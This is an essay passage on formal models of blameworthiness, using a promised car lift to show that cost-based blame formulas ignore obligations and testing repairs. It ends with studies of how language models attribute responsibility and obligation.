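Suppose Ben asks for his lift and Ana refuses. Her score for his walk comes from five steps.

1. Choose a bad outcome, here that Ben walks home in the rain.
2. Pick something else Ana could have done, and subtract the chance of the outcome if she had done it from the chance given what she did. If Ana refuses, there is a 90% chance that Ben walks, because somebody else may pick him up. If she drives him, there is no chance. The difference, written δ, is 0.9. (A negative difference counts as 0.)
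3. Work out how much more the alternative would have cost her. Suppose driving costs 2 points in time and petrol, and refusing costs nothing. The extra cost, k, is 2. If the alternative would have been cheaper, k is 0.
4. Choose a number N that is larger than the cost of any action open to her, and multiply δ by (N − k)/N. If N is 10, this gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.
5. Do the same for every other alternative and keep the highest result.

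Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include cost because of cases like Bob's. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, so he did nothing and Tom died. Bob's choice determined whether Tom lived, but we don't usually blame people for failing to sacrifice themselves. If N is only slightly larger than the cost of dying, Bob's score is close to 0.

Ana's score depends heavily on N. It falls to 0.18 if N is 2.5 and rises to about 0.88 if N is 100. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that how far cost should reduce blame is "somewhat subjective", and they expect N to vary with the situation.

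### Three people with the same score

Now suppose Ana switches off her phone, and Ben would certainly have asked her for a lift if he could have reached her. In a third version, without Ana, a stranger with an empty car knows that Ben needs a lift and drives past.

| What happens | Chance that Ben walks | Chance if this person had driven him | Extra cost of driving | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
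| Ana refuses | 90% | 0% | 2 | 0.72 |
| Ana switches off her phone | 90% | 0% | 2 | 0.72 |
| The stranger drives past | 90% | 0% | 2 | 0.72 |

The formula has no term for obligation, so Ana's promise doesn't change the scores. They can differ only if the chances or the costs differ.

Small changes to the costs can even favour avoidance. If embarrassment adds 1 point to Ana's cost of refusing Ben, driving him would cost only 1 point more than refusing, and her score for refusing rises to 0.81. Her score for switching off her phone stays at 0.72, because doing so spares her the embarrassment.

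The score for switching off the phone also depends on the alternative we compare it with. The table compares it with the whole plan of leaving the phone on and then driving. If we compare switching it off only with leaving it on, and predict that Ana would then have refused to drive, Ben walks either way and her score is 0. Her own unwillingness to drive then excuses her, as it does under actualism.

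Timing matters similarly if she lends out her car. At six she has no alternative, so her score is 0. At noon, if there is a 50% chance that Ben will ask, he has a 45% chance of ending up walking, and driving him has an expected extra cost of 1 point. Her score for lending the car is then 0.45 × 0.9, or about 0.41.

In cases of wilful ignorance, the score depends on whose probabilities we use. If Ana thinks it 80% likely that Ben's unread message asks for a lift, her score is about 0.60 based on her own beliefs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not always use the agent's own beliefs. For a doctor who was too lazy to read a warning about a drug's side effects, they suggest using the probabilities he should have had. If Ana should have read the message, her score is 0.72, the same as for refusing. But what someone should have known depends on what they had a duty to find out, so the calculation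 now depends on an obligation. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) takes a similar approach to dividing blame between people and AI systems, and bases each party's assumed knowledge on standards for responsible AI.

The formula also doesn't lower blame for someone who does harm by fulfilling a duty. Suppose Ana misses her sister's dinner to drive Ben home as she promised. Driving him made it certain that she would miss the dinner, and she could have gone to the dinner instead, which would have been easier. Her score for missing it is therefore 1, the highest possible, and it would also be 1 if she had stayed at home to watch television. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recognise the general problem. On their definition, someone who diverts a trolley to save five people can be fully blameworthy for the one death, and they concede that other people might call this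 "responsible". They define intention separately and don't say how to combine it with blameworthiness.

Cao and Naumov (2019), in *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games*, also measure blame without mentioning duties. They begin with the case of a two-year-old girl who was run over in the Chinese city of Foshan in 2011. Eighteen people passed her before anyone helped. In their logic, people are to blame for an outcome if they could have prevented it, and the degree depends on how much they would have had to sacrifice to do so. A passer-by and the girl's own father would be blamed equally if they had the same options.

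Cao and Naumov also question how to measure cost. Suppose helping the girl would cost a passer-by 1,000 yuan in medical bills, and he is on his way to spend 1,000 yuan on a wheelchair for his sick child. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's method does not reduce his blame, because helping would cost him no more than he was about to spend. Cao and Naumov think we should count the full 1,000 yuan. That seems fairer to him, but it would reduce blame just as much for a man on his way to buy a television. If anything excuses the father, it is that he was looking after his child.

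In *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, Hammond and Belle (2018) built a program that learned probabilities and costs from records of people's decisions, then applied Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula. They tested it on simulated lung cancer treatment, a management game with over 1,000 players, and a small survey about trolley problems.

One trolley result shows that the program doesn't account for duty. Five people are on the main track, and a switch to divert the trolley works 60% of the time. The program gave someone who used the switch a blame score of 0.307 for the five deaths, because he could have saved everyone for certain by jumping in front of the trolley. Few people think anyone has a duty to do that. Hammond and Belle mainly checked that scores were zero or higher where they expected them to be, and acknowledged that a proper test might need a large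 survey of people's opinions.

### Ways to add the obligation

We could treat the broken promise as a separate bad outcome, since the formula scores each outcome separately. Ana is certain to break her promise if she refuses, so she scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.80 for that outcome, and the stranger scores 0. But if she promised only to drive Ben when asked, she also scores 0 for switching off her phone. This change therefore rewards forestalling, as counting violations did in the logic. It also gives a refusal two scores, one for the walk and one for the promise, with no rule for combining them.

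A second fix is to multiply the score for Ben's walk by a weight, such as 1 for someone with a duty to him and 0.2 for everyone else. The stranger's score falls to 0.14 but stays above zero, which seems right if strangers deserve a little blame for ignoring people who need help. More serious duties could have larger weights, though we would then have to rescale the scores to keep them below 1.

A third repair is to calculate a score only if the person had an obligation to prevent the outcome. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) similarly suggests using what agents ought to do to decide when to blame them. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (2019) instead defines a duty to warn in terms of blame, as a kind of "second-order blameworthiness". This repair resembles the path model's treatment of unintentional harm. It has to count general duties as well as promises, or a stranger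 who pushed Ben into a puddle would escape blame.

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2018) gets a similar result by changing what counts as a cause. In his example, Billy is ill in a hospital with 100 doctors, only one of whom is assigned to him, and nobody gives him his medicine. Any of the doctors could have treated him, so on a simple definition all 100 caused his continued illness. Halpern therefore ranks situations by how normal they are. Assigned doctors normally treat their patients and other doctors don't, so only the assigned doctor's failure counts as a cause. Ana's promise could single her out from the passing drivers in the same way. But "normal" can mean either usual or required. If assigned doctors in some hospital usually forgot their patients, we would still want to blame them.

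Finally, we could add a cost to any action that breaks a promise. If this cost were 5 points, driving Ben would have a lower cost than refusing him, so cost would no longer reduce Ana's blame and her score would rise to 0.90.

Only this repair also helps when fulfilling a duty does harm. If Ana had gone to her sister's dinner, she would have broken her promise at a cost of 5, which is 3 more than the cost of driving, so her score for missing the dinner falls from 1 to 0.70. Someone who missed it to watch television still scores 1.

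But the cost can only remove a discount on blame. If driving had no cost, Ana and the stranger would both score 0.90, however solemn her promise was. The costs must also reflect how much the promise ought to matter to Ana. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner normally base costs on the agent's own preferences, which would give Ana the discount again if she cared nothing for promises.

The table shows each repair twice for the switched-off phone, because the result depends on what Ana owed Ben.

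| Method | Ana refuses | Phone off, if she only had to drive when asked | Phone off, if she also had to stay reachable | Stranger drives past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Broken duty as the outcome | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Weight of 1 or 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Obligation first | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Broken duty as a cost | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

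None of the repairs can tell us which of the two phone columns applies, so none can settle whether forestalling deserves blame.

To avoid writing down a separate duty for every way of dodging a request, we could change the question in the third repair so that the machine checks whether Ana would have had an obligation if she hadn't kept it from arising. This covers the switched-off phone, but not the person who booked a root canal, because that person was free to refuse the lift anyway.

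Stacey would have had an obligation to set up the dean's projector if she hadn't warned him. But because she warned him, he can find somebody else, so her warning hardly raises the chance that he ends up without a projector, and her score is low. If nobody else could do it, her score would be high unless we also counted breaking her obligation to the History Department as a cost. So the question about obligation probably works best when we also count the costs of broken duties.

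### Do language models use obligations?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can judge a story without anyone writing a formula. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may have picked up how people use obligations to assign blame. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested 32 of these models in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They accessed nine through companies' services, including GPT-5-mini, Grok-4.3 and Claude-Haiku-4.5, and could run the other 23 themselves.

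The researchers used two kinds of story, in English and Chinese. Some were short scenarios based on earlier psychological research, about events such as an allergic reaction, a laboratory accident or a military strike. In one, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings. A platoon leader chooses the one where he knows workers are cleaning, and a soldier who also knows about them carries out the order. The others were rewritten from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict.

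For each person, the models answered one question about how responsible that person was and another about how much to blame them, choosing from "no", "low", "medium" and "high". Two social psychologists independently answered the same questions. They agreed with each other on 7,639 of the 8,800 questions (86.8%), and Yu and colleagues kept only those.

On average, the models matched the psychologists' answers on 43.1% of the responsibility questions and 39.8% of the blame questions. GPT-5-mini did best on responsibility (56.9%) and Grok-4.3 on blame (60.0%). The models were better at ranking the people in a story by blame than by responsibility, so some of their errors on blame came from assigning the wrong level of blame to people they had ranked correctly. Larger models generally agreed more with the psychologists, and the study mostly used the companies' smaller models, so their strongest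 ones would probably do better.

Some scenarios involve a supervisory obligation, in which a parent, academic supervisor or manager may have to answer for a mistake by a child, student or intern. These are the percentages of correct answers for those scenarios. The hand-written rule received the correct information about five factors, including whether each person had an obligation to prevent the harm.

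| Who answers | Responsibility | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51.9% | 66.6% |
| Grok-4.3 | 39.3% | 46.1% |
| Hand-written rule | 20.1% | 29.0% |
| Always the commonest answer in the scenarios | 60.2% | 29.0% |

GPT-5-mini was the best of the 32 models at judging both blame and responsibility. It judged blame well, but on responsibility it did worse than a program that always answered "high". It is unclear from the figures whether the models were too lenient towards the supervisor or towards the person who made the mistake.

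Adding a term for obligation to a rule for assigning blame is not enough if the rest of the rule cancels it. The hand-written rule, which performed poorly, included obligation but held people responsible only if they had practical control over the outcome. A parent may have had little control over what a child did that afternoon and still have had a duty to supervise.

Yu and colleagues also trained a simple statistical classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether the person in the story had an obligation to prevent the harm. They did this for five of the smaller models, which have between about 1 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Guessing would be right half the time. In three of the models, accuracy approached 90%, and for the scenarios, the classifier was tested on types of story it had not seen in training.

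They then altered the models' internal activity to strengthen or weaken the pattern associated with obligation. In all five models, strengthening it in some of the middle and later layers tended to raise ratings of responsibility and blame, and weakening it tended to lower them. Random changes of the same size did not have the same effect. Of the five factors, only intention had an equally consistent effect.

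This is good evidence that these models represent something closely related to obligation, and that it can affect their judgements in the direction we would expect in people. It doesn't show that they use it as people do. Yu and colleagues point out that the factors can occur together in stories, so the pattern may include other information. According to the path model, people consider obligation mainly when harm is unintentional, and these tests did not check whether the models do the same. Prompting the models to consider all five factors before answering raised their average accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.9%, while prompting them to reason step by step raised it to 43.1%.

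None of the eight types of constructed scenario is about someone avoiding an obligation. The definition of obligation also leaves out a subordinate's duty to obey, because it covers only duties to prevent harm.

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), people's moral judgements changed a lot when a story involved a duty of care or loyalty, for instance when someone broke the law for a parent instead of a stranger. Many models' judgements changed less, or inconsistently, though some of the better models responded when the duty of care was clear, as when someone intervened in a sibling's rehabilitation. The gap between people and models was even larger for explicit commands. When soldiers had orders to stand down while civilians were in danger, changing the details of the story shifted people's judgements substantially but barely affected the models'. The paper suggests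 that models treat an order as decisive because companies train them to follow instructions. If so, a model might be too ready to accept an order as a justification, even where most people would think it created no duty to obey.

A model can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared people with five models on stories about whistleblowers, who may report wrongdoing out of duty, concern for others, self-interest or rivalry. The models broadly reproduced some patterns in people's judgements, but they judged the whistleblowers kinder and less hostile than people did. In four of the five models, suspicion of a competitive motive was also less closely connected with judgements of character than it was in people.

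This matters for avoidance because people often object to the motive. A model that tends to infer good motives might infer that Ana lent her car to help a neighbour, when a person would suspect that she wanted to get out of driving Ben.
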